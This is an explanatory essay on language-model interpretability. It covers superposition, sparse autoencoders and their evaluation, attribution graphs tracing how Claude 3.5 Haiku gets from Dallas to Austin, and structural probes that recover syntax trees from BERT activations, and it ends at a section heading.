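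Let the network store three concepts as vectors of length 1, pointing in evenly spaced directions: "Korean" is (1, 0), "citation" is (−0.5, 0.87) and "dialogue" is (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, study networks of this form:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

Here $x$ lists how strongly each concept is present, the columns of $W$ are the concept vectors, and $h$ is the stored activation. To read the concepts back, the network takes the dot product of $h$ with each concept vector, adds a constant $b$ (zero in this example), and applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

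| Concepts present | Stored activation | Dot products | Read back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Korean, citation | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The −0.5s in the first row are interference, meaning that one concept shows up in the readings for the others. ReLU sets these negative values to zero, so the network reads back a single concept perfectly. When two concepts are present, each comes back at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. But if each concept independently appears at 1% of text positions, only about 1% of the positions with any of them have more than one, so the network can represent a third concept with occasional errors.

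Interference can also be positive, and ReLU alone doesn't remove it. For example, five evenly spaced unit vectors in two dimensions each have a dot product of 0.31 with their neighbours. Setting $b$ to −0.31 removes this interference but also lowers the correct concept's output from 1 to 0.69. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with five concepts and two dimensions. When all the concepts were common, it stored only the two most important, and it began to store more as the concepts became rarer. *Alternative Models of Superposition* fits dozens of concepts into two dimensions with a training objective that counts only errors on the concepts present.

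If the two stored numbers are the values of two neurons, the first neuron's value changes in response to Korean, citations and dialogue. No short label for that neuron could be accurate, even though the network as a whole distinguishes the three concepts.

Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common contexts that each require a different next word. If the neuron turns on in only one context, the model predicts that word perfectly but splits its prediction evenly among three words in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on in two contexts, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two contexts. In line with this,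 they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still hard to interpret.

### Finding the directions without a list of concepts

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to undo superposition. It is built like the transcoders that WeightLens uses, but it reproduces the activation that it receives. For an activation $x$, it computes

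$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_i \cdot (x - b_d) + b_i\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, $e_i$ is its encoder vector, $b_i$ is a constant, and $d_i$ is its decoder or dictionary vector, which has length 1. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a fixed vector $b_d$ plus each dictionary vector times its strength. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

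$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

on average over a great many activations. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, the second penalises using many features or strong ones, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

The example with three concepts shows why the second term is necessary. The three vectors add up to zero, so the activation (1, 0) equals 1 "Korean" but also 2 "Korean" plus 1 "citation" plus 1 "dialogue". Both sums reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the penalty is $\lambda$ for the first and $4\lambda$ for the second, so training favors the first, which is the right one. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) argues more generally that superposition is only useful if concepts are rarely active, so a search for sums with few terms may find the concepts that the network stored.

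The researchers choose the number of features, the value of $\lambda$ and the form of the sum. They don't supply any concepts, so this is a more direct attempt to discover them than training a probe. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, applied the method to a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activations, and concentrated on one with 4,096 features.

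Training produces a numbered list of vectors. Researchers label them with the method of Bills and colleagues, using the feature's strength in place of the neuron's value. Bricken and colleagues selected texts from the whole range of strengths, because a unit whose strongest examples share a clear meaning can
 respond to unrelated texts more weakly. Others predicted only whether a given text activates the feature, not how strongly. The research group EleutherAI put the cost of labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The scores used to judge these labels all depend on a second language model, the simulator. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) point out that a high score may reflect the simulator's own skill at spotting patterns as much as the quality of the label.

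### The case that features are the model's own units

The best-documented example is a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training text, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Someone who looked only at neurons would have missed it. Bricken and colleagues searched for neurons with Arabic script among the 20 examples that activated them most, and found only one neuron, which had a single Arabic example. The feature's vector draws on at least 27 neurons.

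The feature also affects the output in the way its label suggests. Subtracting it from the activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When the researchers gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and fixed the feature at its highest observed strength, the model continued in Arabic script. Anthropic later amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model kept bringing up the bridge. This 2024 public demonstration was known as Golden Gate Claude.

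I think these interventions are the strongest evidence for features, because the autoencoder is trained only on activations, and its training doesn't take into account what the rest of the model does with them. If the features were only patterns in the text, we would have no particular reason to expect them to have matching effects on the output.

The Arabic feature was hand-picked, but typical features also did well. One of the researchers rated 412 samples from 162 neurons and features for how well an explanation fitted, without knowing which were which. A score above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he couldn't come up with a hypothesis.

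The autoencoder with 4,096 features had three for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits, but the researchers could not explain the third until they decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. This is a fairly clear case of researchers learning a distinction from the network, since nobody would have thought to train a probe for it.

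### Different seeds, different sizes

If features are the model's own units, repeating the procedure should give roughly the same ones. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from different random starting weights, trained an autoencoder on it, and looked for the closest match to each of their original features. The median correlation between a feature and its match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. That is a good result for features in general, but half of them had a correlation below 0.72. In a more direct test on larger models, Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data, but from different starting weights, learn different features.

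The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. There was one feature for base64 in a dictionary of 512 features, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in a dictionary of 16,384. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. They conjecture that there is an ideal set of very specific features, and that smaller dictionaries summarise it. If so, splitting is harmless and even convenient, since a researcher can choose how much detail to see.

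Lewis Smith's *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) gives an example where a more detailed dictionary is worse. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes by adding one of three colour vectors to one of three shape vectors. The right dictionary has six entries, but a large autoencoder could instead learn nine, one for each combination such as "red circle". The sparsity penalty encourages this. If the vectors for "red" and "circle" have length 1 and are perpendicular, using both adds a penalty of $2\lambda$, while a single "red circle" vector has to supply a length of only √2 and adds about $1.41\lambda$. The dictionary with nine entries reconstructs every activation perfectly and gets a better training score, but it hides how the model combines colours with shapes.

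The same pressure produces feature absorption. For example, an autoencoder might have one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Activating both on "short" increases the sparsity penalty. Training can reduce that penalty by building the starts-with-S direction into the "short" vector and leaving the general feature inactive on that word. The label "words that start with S" then looks right on almost every example but fails on "short", and the label doesn't show where such exceptions are. This gap comes from the autoencoder, and the model itself may well represent "starts with S" consistently.

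### Comparisons with random baselines

A feature can also look meaningful because the text is meaningful, regardless of what the network does with it. To check for this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each of their transformer's weight matrices and trained an autoencoder on the result. The autoencoder still learned many features for single words, such as "nature" and "file", but the other features made little sense to them. They concluded that training had given the original model a richer structure. In 2025, however, Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders can also produce interpretable features for randomly initialised Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two results may be compatible, because even a random network's activations contain information about the input word, which is enough to label many features accurately.

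Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders recover the right features when those features are known. They built artificial activations of 100 numbers, each the sum of an average of 20 vectors from a known list of 3,200. They then trained four current autoencoder designs, giving each the correct dictionary size and average number of active features. They measured the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstruction no better than the average activation and 1 for a perfect one.

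A good reconstruction is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. When all 3,200 features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance, which would normally be considered fairly good, but one of these three had found only 3 features. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for every activation, found 99.9% of the features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK then found 43% of the features and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

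The same team then studied a real model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, whose correct features are unknown. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three partly random versions. One kept its dictionary vectors at their random starting values and trained only the encoder. Another kept the encoder vectors random. In the third, "soft-frozen" version, the dictionary vectors could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular).

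The soft-frozen version did almost as well as the fully trained one, explaining 79% of the variance compared with 85%. A language model that used its feature labels to judge whether a text would activate a feature was right 88% of the time, compared with 90% for the ordinary autoencoder's labels and 50% for guessing. The team also tested edits, such as replacing feature values at "Paris" with values from "Tokyo" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The soft-frozen version matched or beat the ordinary one on these edits.

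Calling the soft-frozen version "random" slightly overstates how random it is. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A vector that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can still have 36% of its squared length in a direction learned in training. Training does improve the features, since the versions with fully frozen parts did clearly worse. They explained about 60% of the variance and scored 0.57–0.63 on the editing test, compared with 0.72–0.74 for full training.

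I find it more worrying that some of the tests barely detect the difference between trained and random dictionaries. In one, researchers use labelled examples to pick the single feature that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews. Completely random dictionary vectors did as well as trained ones on this test, with an accuracy of 0.70. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves, which seems right.

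Linear probes are another simple baseline, and Feldhus and Kopf cite results in which they outperform sparse autoencoders. This matters a lot to anyone who already knows which concept they want to detect. It matters less for discovering new concepts, because a probe needs labelled examples, and no one had any for "base64 that encodes ordinary text".

### Back to neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Previous comparisons often measured a layer's output, which sums the contributions of all its neurons. Arora and colleagues instead measured each neuron's value before this sum, and used a better gradient-based method to estimate how much each neuron contributes to a particular output.

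Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters and more than 450,000 neurons. They used 300 pairs of sentences, such as "The parents are" and "The parent is", to rank the neurons by their effect on the choice of verb. Then they set all but the top-ranked neurons to their average values and tested the model on 40 new pairs. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and setting only those neurons to their averages removed nearly all of it. Circuits made of autoencoder features needed to be about as large.

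Neurons also have the advantage of representing a layer's activations exactly. Replacing those activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction makes the model's predictions worse. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformer, this replacement removed 21% of the layer's contribution to prediction when the autoencoder had 4,096 features, and 5.5% when it had 131,072.

This doesn't contradict the finding that the typical neuron has no sensible label. Arora and colleagues asked which neurons matter for one task, while Bricken and colleagues asked what a neuron responds to across all text. A neuron can help with plural verbs in these sentences and do several unrelated things elsewhere. Labels are also a weak point for Arora and colleagues. On a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they traced 257 neurons automatically, then picked 23 by hand for their especially meaningful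 descriptions. Each description was the best of 20 candidates, chosen by how well a simulator could use it to predict the neuron. The resulting picture must be neat partly because of this selection.

### Would a complete list of features be enough?

Even if autoencoders worked perfectly, a complete, labelled catalogue of features would fully describe the model only if two further assumptions held. The first is the strong linear representation hypothesis, that practically everything the network represents is a direction. The second is that people can understand each direction's meaning in isolation. In his essay, Smith calls the combination the strong feature hypothesis and asks whether both assumptions hold. Some researchers have proposed making models safe by listing all their features and checking each one, which depends on both assumptions.

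Smith objects to the second assumption, arguing that a variable can have a clear role in a computation without standing for anything in the text. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter. The texts on which the counter equals 7 would have nothing obvious in common, but anyone who had read the program would understand what the counter does. Smith also found features in small models that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in a particular grammatical task, but seemed to stand for something narrower judging by the texts that activated them most. He argues that a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it, which can vary between contexts.

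He argues against the first assumption using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation. A chess program may prefer one move to another because it searched 200 moves ahead and found better positions. The preference is real and predictable, but the program may have no internal state that represents the reason for it. Similarly, a bacterium acts as if its goal were to reproduce, without representing that goal anywhere. If a language model had a goal only in this sense, a complete catalogue of its features wouldn't include the goal.

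One reader of the essay objected that current experiments can't distinguish a network that lacks linear representations from one whose linear representations people can't interpret. Smith agreed that experiments that could tell them apart are hard to design, and said that finding them should perhaps be a higher priority. Another reader argued that we should expect directions wherever a network has to make a decision, since a single direction is perpendicular to the boundary between the options. Smith replied that this is an empirical question, and that the best reason to believe in directions is that people keep finding robust examples, including Golden Gate Claude. He answered the complaint that nobody holds the strong hypothesis by saying that research plans can depend on it even if no one would defend it when asked.

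Smith also mentions the prediction that, if there is a true set of features, a large and well-tuned enough autoencoder should settle on it. In 2024 he knew of no evidence for this, even in artificial cases. The later experiment provides such a case, since TopK achieved 99.9% recovery, but only when all features were equally common and the dictionary was exactly the right size. Recovery dropped to 43% when the frequencies varied.

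I think Smith is right about complete catalogues, but as he says himself, his argument doesn't count against the individual examples. We can learn from one feature whether a model has an internal state for Arabic script, even if some other features aren't interpretable.

### What a label adds

A trained autoencoder specifies exactly when each feature is active and which vector it adds. A label such as "Arabic script" is much less precise, but it lets people predict, in terms they already understand, how the feature will behave in cases nobody has examined.

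Some of these predictions are about things that weren't used to produce the label. Bricken and colleagues had their model Claude label features from the texts that activated them, then judge from the label alone whether a feature would make a given word more likely to come next. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither the autoencoder's training nor the labelling used information about a feature's effect on the next word, so a label that predicts this effect describes something about how the model uses the feature.

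Describing a neuron or feature in words also introduces problems that the numbers didn't have. Feldhus and Kopf note that a label can only reflect concepts present in the texts researchers used. A label can also be ambiguous, as Huang and colleagues found when they tested "years between 2000 and 2003". The encoder vector determines whether the neuron or feature responds to "2003", but the label leaves this unclear because English speakers disagree about whether "between" includes the endpoints. The researchers had to decide what the label meant before they could find out whether it was true.

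## Tracing a two-step inference from Dallas to Austin

A feature label describes a single internal state. To explain an answer, researchers also need to know which states affected which others. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tries to trace these effects in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku assigns "Austin" a probability of 98%. A person would probably reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Haiku could do the same, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data. Both methods give the same answer, so the researchers had to examine the model's internal states to tell which one it used.

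### A stand-in with readable parts

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method, which begins by building a second model whose parts are easier to read. The parts are transcoder features, like those that WeightLens labels, but here each feature can write to many layers. It reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the output of the neurons at that layer and every later one. This design is called a cross-layer transcoder. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature strengths $a^{\ell}$ and the reconstructed neuron output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

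$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training needs no list of concepts and works much as it does for a sparse autoencoder, except that $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ has to match the neurons' true output at every layer. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

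Letting each feature write to many layers makes the later diagrams much shorter. When Ameisen and colleagues used an ordinary transcoder for each layer on the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they found a seven-step chain of "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in the first layer.

Replacing all the neurons with the features gives a fairly rough copy of the model, which the researchers call a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacements for a smaller research model with 18 layers, using text where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Their best replacement predicted the same token about 50% of the time. Its transcoder had an average reconstruction error of 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for Haiku's, so a replacement for Haiku may well match the original less often.

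To get around this, the researchers make a corrected copy for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between the features' output and the neurons' output at every layer and position, and add it back as a fixed error term. They also fix how much each attention head attends to each position, using the values from the original run. The resulting "local" replacement model gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that one prompt. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the match is exact because the error terms make up for whatever the transcoder misses. The match therefore isn't evidence that the features are right.

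### From millions of connections to one diagram

Once attention is fixed, the formula behind WeightLens extends to features at different positions in the text. The direct effect of an active feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is the strength of $s$ times a connection weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

The weight $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum over all direct routes from source $s$ to target $t$, including those through attention heads. A feature's total input is the sum of the effects of all its sources. In an invented example, a "Dallas" feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature adds 2 to that feature's input. If a "state" feature and an error term each add 0.5, the total is 3, and "Dallas" supplies two-thirds of it.

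An *attribution graph* records these effects for one prompt and one output token. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the effects, rescale them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1, and put the results in a matrix $M$. Then they compute

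$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I.$$

$M$ covers paths of one step, $M^2$ paths of two steps, and so on, so $B$ gives the total influence of each node on every other. If "Dallas" supplies two-thirds of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies half of the input to "Austin", then "Dallas" has an influence of one-third on "Austin" through that path. By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This leaves about one node in ten and about one connection in 500.

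The remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so Lindsey and colleagues simplified it by hand. They read the texts that activated each feature and the words it promoted, then grouped features that seemed to have the same role. One feature in their "Texas" group responds to text about law and government in the state. No feature in the group simply means Texas, but the researchers judged that together they represent Texas in general in this sentence. The "capital" group includes a feature that also activates on a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong. They put a feature that responds to landmarks in central Texas in a "say Austin" group because its main effect here is to promote the word "Austin".

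The features and their connections came from the transcoder, but Lindsey and colleagues grouped and named the features themselves. They call this step subjective and say it probably loses information.

In the finished diagram, "Dallas" features and, to a lesser extent, "state" features activate "Texas" features. "Capital" features activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals in general. "Texas" and "say a capital" then both promote "Austin", partly by way of "say Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "say Austin", so the graph contains both the two-step route and a shortcut. Someone testing only for the two-step route could easily have found it and missed the shortcut. The researchers say they wouldn't have guessed the need for a separate "say a capital" step.

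### Swapping Texas for California

To test whether this account of the replacement model also holds for Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues changed Haiku's own activations. They fixed their labels and groups beforehand, then first set one group at a time to −2 times its normal strength. Suppressing "Dallas" also suppressed "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku favoured other state capitals, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. When they suppressed "say a capital" instead, Haiku continued with something other than a capital.

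They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching group of "California" features. Returning to the Dallas prompt, they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California". If Haiku uses the state to work out the answer, it should now name California's capital. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports the result of this swap and four others:

| Features that replaced "Texas" | Strength | Haiku's top answer | Probability |
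|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The prompt still mentioned Dallas and asked about a state, so a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain why Haiku would answer "Constantinople". But the last three swaps needed a much stronger intervention, which the researchers take as a sign that places other than US states fit less naturally into this circuit.

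Some of the other results are weaker evidence than they look. Ameisen and colleagues point out that their procedure nearly guarantees that the direct effects in a graph will appear. With attention fixed, the effect of "Dallas" on "Texas" is the same multiplication that produced the graph, so a drop in "Texas" after suppressing "Dallas" proves little. The later effects, above all the change in Haiku's answer, are better evidence because they could have turned out differently.

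The intervention strengths are also somewhat arbitrary. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features well beyond their normal range to change the output, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism. They also typically tried several layers for each intervention and used the one with the largest effect.

### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. The method does badly on prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, on long chains of reasoning, and on unusual text for which the transcoder has no suitable features. In one case, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malware. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came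 from.

Because the attention shares are fixed, the graph shows what information moved from one position to another, but not why attention moved it. For example, Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how attention located it. In simpler models, an attention head finds the name by attending to whatever followed "Aunt" the last time. When Haiku correctly picks option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer to the letter B but doesn't show how Haiku recognised 1945 as correct. For "The dogs near the tree", such a graph could show plural information arriving from "dogs" without explaining why attention went to "dogs" rather than "tree".

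Ameisen and colleagues say this makes the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases. The Dallas prompt suits the method because answering it mostly requires recalling facts, which the features can capture.

### Whose mechanism is it?

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the explanation primarily explains the replacement model. They compare this model to a model organism in biology, a manageable animal that researchers study to draw conclusions about another animal by analogy. They argue that people call the transcoder faithful because its outputs match the original's, but two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. The readable parts might therefore correspond to nothing in Haiku.

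This slightly understates how closely the transcoder has to follow the original. It is trained to match the neurons' output at every layer, not only the final answer, which limits the routes it can take to "Austin". But Ameisen and colleagues concede that even a perfect match on the training data wouldn't guarantee the same mechanism. If two properties of a text always occurred together in training, the neurons could respond to one and a transcoder feature to the other, and the feature would make no errors until a text had only one of the two. The cross-layer design can also hide steps. In the Copenhagen example, the ordinary transcoders showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph omits this interaction. If Haiku's neurons do something similar, the shorter diagram is easier to read partly because it leaves out steps the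 model takes.

But the researchers measured the effect of the swap in Haiku itself, which answered "Sacramento". If the substitute model misdescribed Haiku, the effects it predicted would tend not to appear. Šekrst and Geld accept this and treat the Dallas test as the best standard available. They say it reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the features the researchers manipulated still belong to the transcoder.

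That reply seems right, but it supports some claims better than others. The swap shows that adding certain vectors to Haiku's activations changes which state's capital it names, and this holds however the researchers found the vectors. That is good evidence that something inside Haiku works like "Texas" in this sentence. It is much weaker evidence that Haiku's computation divides into the features in the diagram, or that the two-step route and the shortcut contribute in the proportions shown.

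Broader tests suggest that the graphs are reliable over short distances. Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effect on later features and the influence that the graph predicted. They also made the same changes to both the 18-layer model and its local replacement. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. An explanation with two or three steps, like the one for Dallas, is therefore more reliable than one with ten. Even short explanations sometimes fail. One graph implied that activating an "unknown name" feature would make Haiku decline to answer, but it didn't.

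*DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to an image generator, FLUX.1, and checks the graphs the same way, by removing features in the original model. It reports fidelity comparable to that in the earlier work on language models.

### Fifty states and no human labels

One sentence is a small sample, and Lindsey and colleagues chose it as an introductory example. Reading a graph also takes a trained person an hour or two. Later researchers have tried to automate the grouping, which lets them repeat the test many times.

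Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, automatically group the features in attribution graphs of Gemma 2, using a public cross-layer transcoder. For each graph, a language model writes four or five short texts about the concepts in the prompt, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". They measure where each feature activates in these texts, then use fixed rules to give it a name and a role. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" joins the "Texas" group, while a later feature that peaks just before "Austin" joins the "say Austin" group.

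Birardi and Paulo then tried to turn each state's answer into every other state's, and succeeded in 72.8% of the 2,450 swaps. Random sets of the same number of features, spread over the same layers, succeeded in 0.7%. Sets chosen for their influence in the graph, regardless of meaning, succeeded in 4.2%. The size of the intervention and the importance of the features therefore can't explain the groups' higher success rate. They also let attention respond normally during the swaps, which removes one of the artificial conditions in the original test.

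This is strong evidence for the labels but less direct evidence for a two-step inference. Birardi and Paulo could swap the city, the state, the capital or any combination, and they counted the best result for each pair. A swap that includes "say Sacramento" features can produce "Sacramento" without going through California. The success rate also varied a lot with the subject. It was 77.8% for the writers of books in which a character appears, 41.7% for the founders of companies that make a product, and 18.9% for painters' first names.

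In three of the four subjects, the random control features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, but they almost never produced the intended new answer. Making "Austin" disappear is therefore poor evidence that a group of features means "Texas", much weaker than making "Sacramento" appear.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, looked for the middle step. They wrote 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as that step and half with a country, and had GPT-5 mini label and group the features in Gemma 2's attribution graphs. GPT-5 mini found a group for the right state or country in 97 of the questions. In two of the others, the features were there but GPT-5 mini missed them, and in the third, the pruned graph contained no such features. Suppressing the middle group made the right answer less likely, and doubling the group's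 strength made that answer more likely.

GPT-5 mini was given the question and Gemma's three most likely answers when it grouped the features. Its training presumably also covered which state Dallas is in, so it had strong hints about which groups to look for. The same team's search through 1,000 Wikipedia snippets is closer to discovery, because nobody specified the mechanism in advance. A language model picked out ten graphs as interesting, and the researchers agreed about two. In one of these, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers and streams were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. When Gemma generated more text, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".

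Patel and colleagues also ran their method on Gemma's own neurons, using a tool from *ADAG* (2026) that traces and groups neurons without a transcoder. This avoids the surrogate objection, since the neurons belong to the original model, but labelling becomes a problem again. In *ADAG*'s experiments on the Dallas question, steering a group of neurons labelled "Austin Dallas capital" reduced the probability of "Austin" to 2.6%, much as its label would suggest. Steering a group whose label mentions Sacramento reduced it further, to 1%, and the most likely output became a pair of asterisks.

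## Recovering grammar from activations

Linguists had described grammar in detail long before language models existed, so researchers can check whether a model's activations fit a linguist's description. This leaves them less freedom to choose labels than they have when they trace how a model gets from Dallas to Austin, where they have to name the parts themselves.

One common description of a sentence's grammar is the dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "Dogs near trees sleep", "dogs" depends on "sleep" because it is the verb's subject, "near" depends on "dogs", and "trees" depends on "near". "Dogs" and "sleep", which have to agree, are one link apart in the tree. "Trees" and "sleep" are three links apart, even though they are next to each other in the sentence.

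### Distances that form a tree

*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) looked for syntax trees in ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018. BERT is a transformer that predicts missing words from the text on both sides. Neither model's training data included syntax trees.

Their structural probe multiplies the activations of two words, $h_i$ and $h_j$, by a matrix $B$ and measures the squared distance between the results:

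$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2.$$

The matrix is necessary because an activation also contains information unrelated to the tree, which $B$ can discard. Hewitt and Manning fitted $B$ on newspaper sentences with existing hand-checked trees, adjusting it until the squared distance between any two words in a sentence was as close as possible to the number of links between them in the tree. They used the same matrix for every sentence.

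Suppose multiplying by $B$ puts "sleep" at (0, 0, 0), "dogs" at (1, 0, 0), "near" at (1, 1, 0) and "trees" at (1, 1, 1).

| Pair | Words apart in the sentence | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| dogs, near | 1 | 1 |
| near, trees | 1 | 1 |
| dogs, sleep | 3 | 1 |
| dogs, trees | 2 | 2 |
| near, sleep | 2 | 2 |
| trees, sleep | 1 | 3 |

To build the tree from these distances, one links the closest pairs of words first, skipping any link that would close a loop, until every word is connected. The three pairs at distance 1 give the right tree. Real distances are less exact, but small errors don't change the tree. If "dogs" and "near" came out at 1.3 and "dogs" and "trees" at 1.8, the procedure would still produce the same links.

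The distances don't show which of two linked words depends on the other. To find this, Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix that makes each word's squared length match its depth in the tree. In the example, the squared lengths of "sleep", "dogs", "near" and "trees" are already 0, 1, 2 and 3, so "sleep" is at the top.

Ordinary, unsquared distances can't reproduce most trees. For example, three words that all depend on a fourth would have to be one unit from it and two units from each other. The fourth word would then lie halfway between each pair, which is impossible for three different points. Squared distances can reproduce these trees, because each link can be a step of one unit at right angles to all the others. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between two words is then the number of links between them. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif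 et al., 2019) proves that any tree of $n$ words fits into $n-1$ dimensions in this way. It adds that random steps would do almost as well, since two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

In the best layer of the larger BERT model, the probe recovered 82.5% of the links in new sentences. Linking each word to the next one recovered 48.9%. The strongest baseline, which passed ELMo's context-free word vectors through a layer with random weights, recovered 59.8%. Accuracy stopped improving once $B$ kept 64 or 128 numbers per word. Each activation has 1,024, so the trees seem to take up only a small part of the space.

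The recovered trees contain mistakes that a parser wouldn't make. Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* shows some in which "the" attaches to a verb. But in the same examples, the subject and verb stay close in the tree no matter how many plural nouns come between them in the sentence, even when the verb has the wrong form. The probe therefore probably isn't just matching singular verbs with singular nouns.

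All of this work tests a hypothesis that Hewitt and Manning already had. They supplied the trees and the idea that squared distance encodes them, then found from the activations that a single matrix also works on sentences that weren't used to fit it. They expected a neural network probe to recover more links, but that result would support a much vaguer claim about how the model stores them.

### Does the probe find grammar or learn it?

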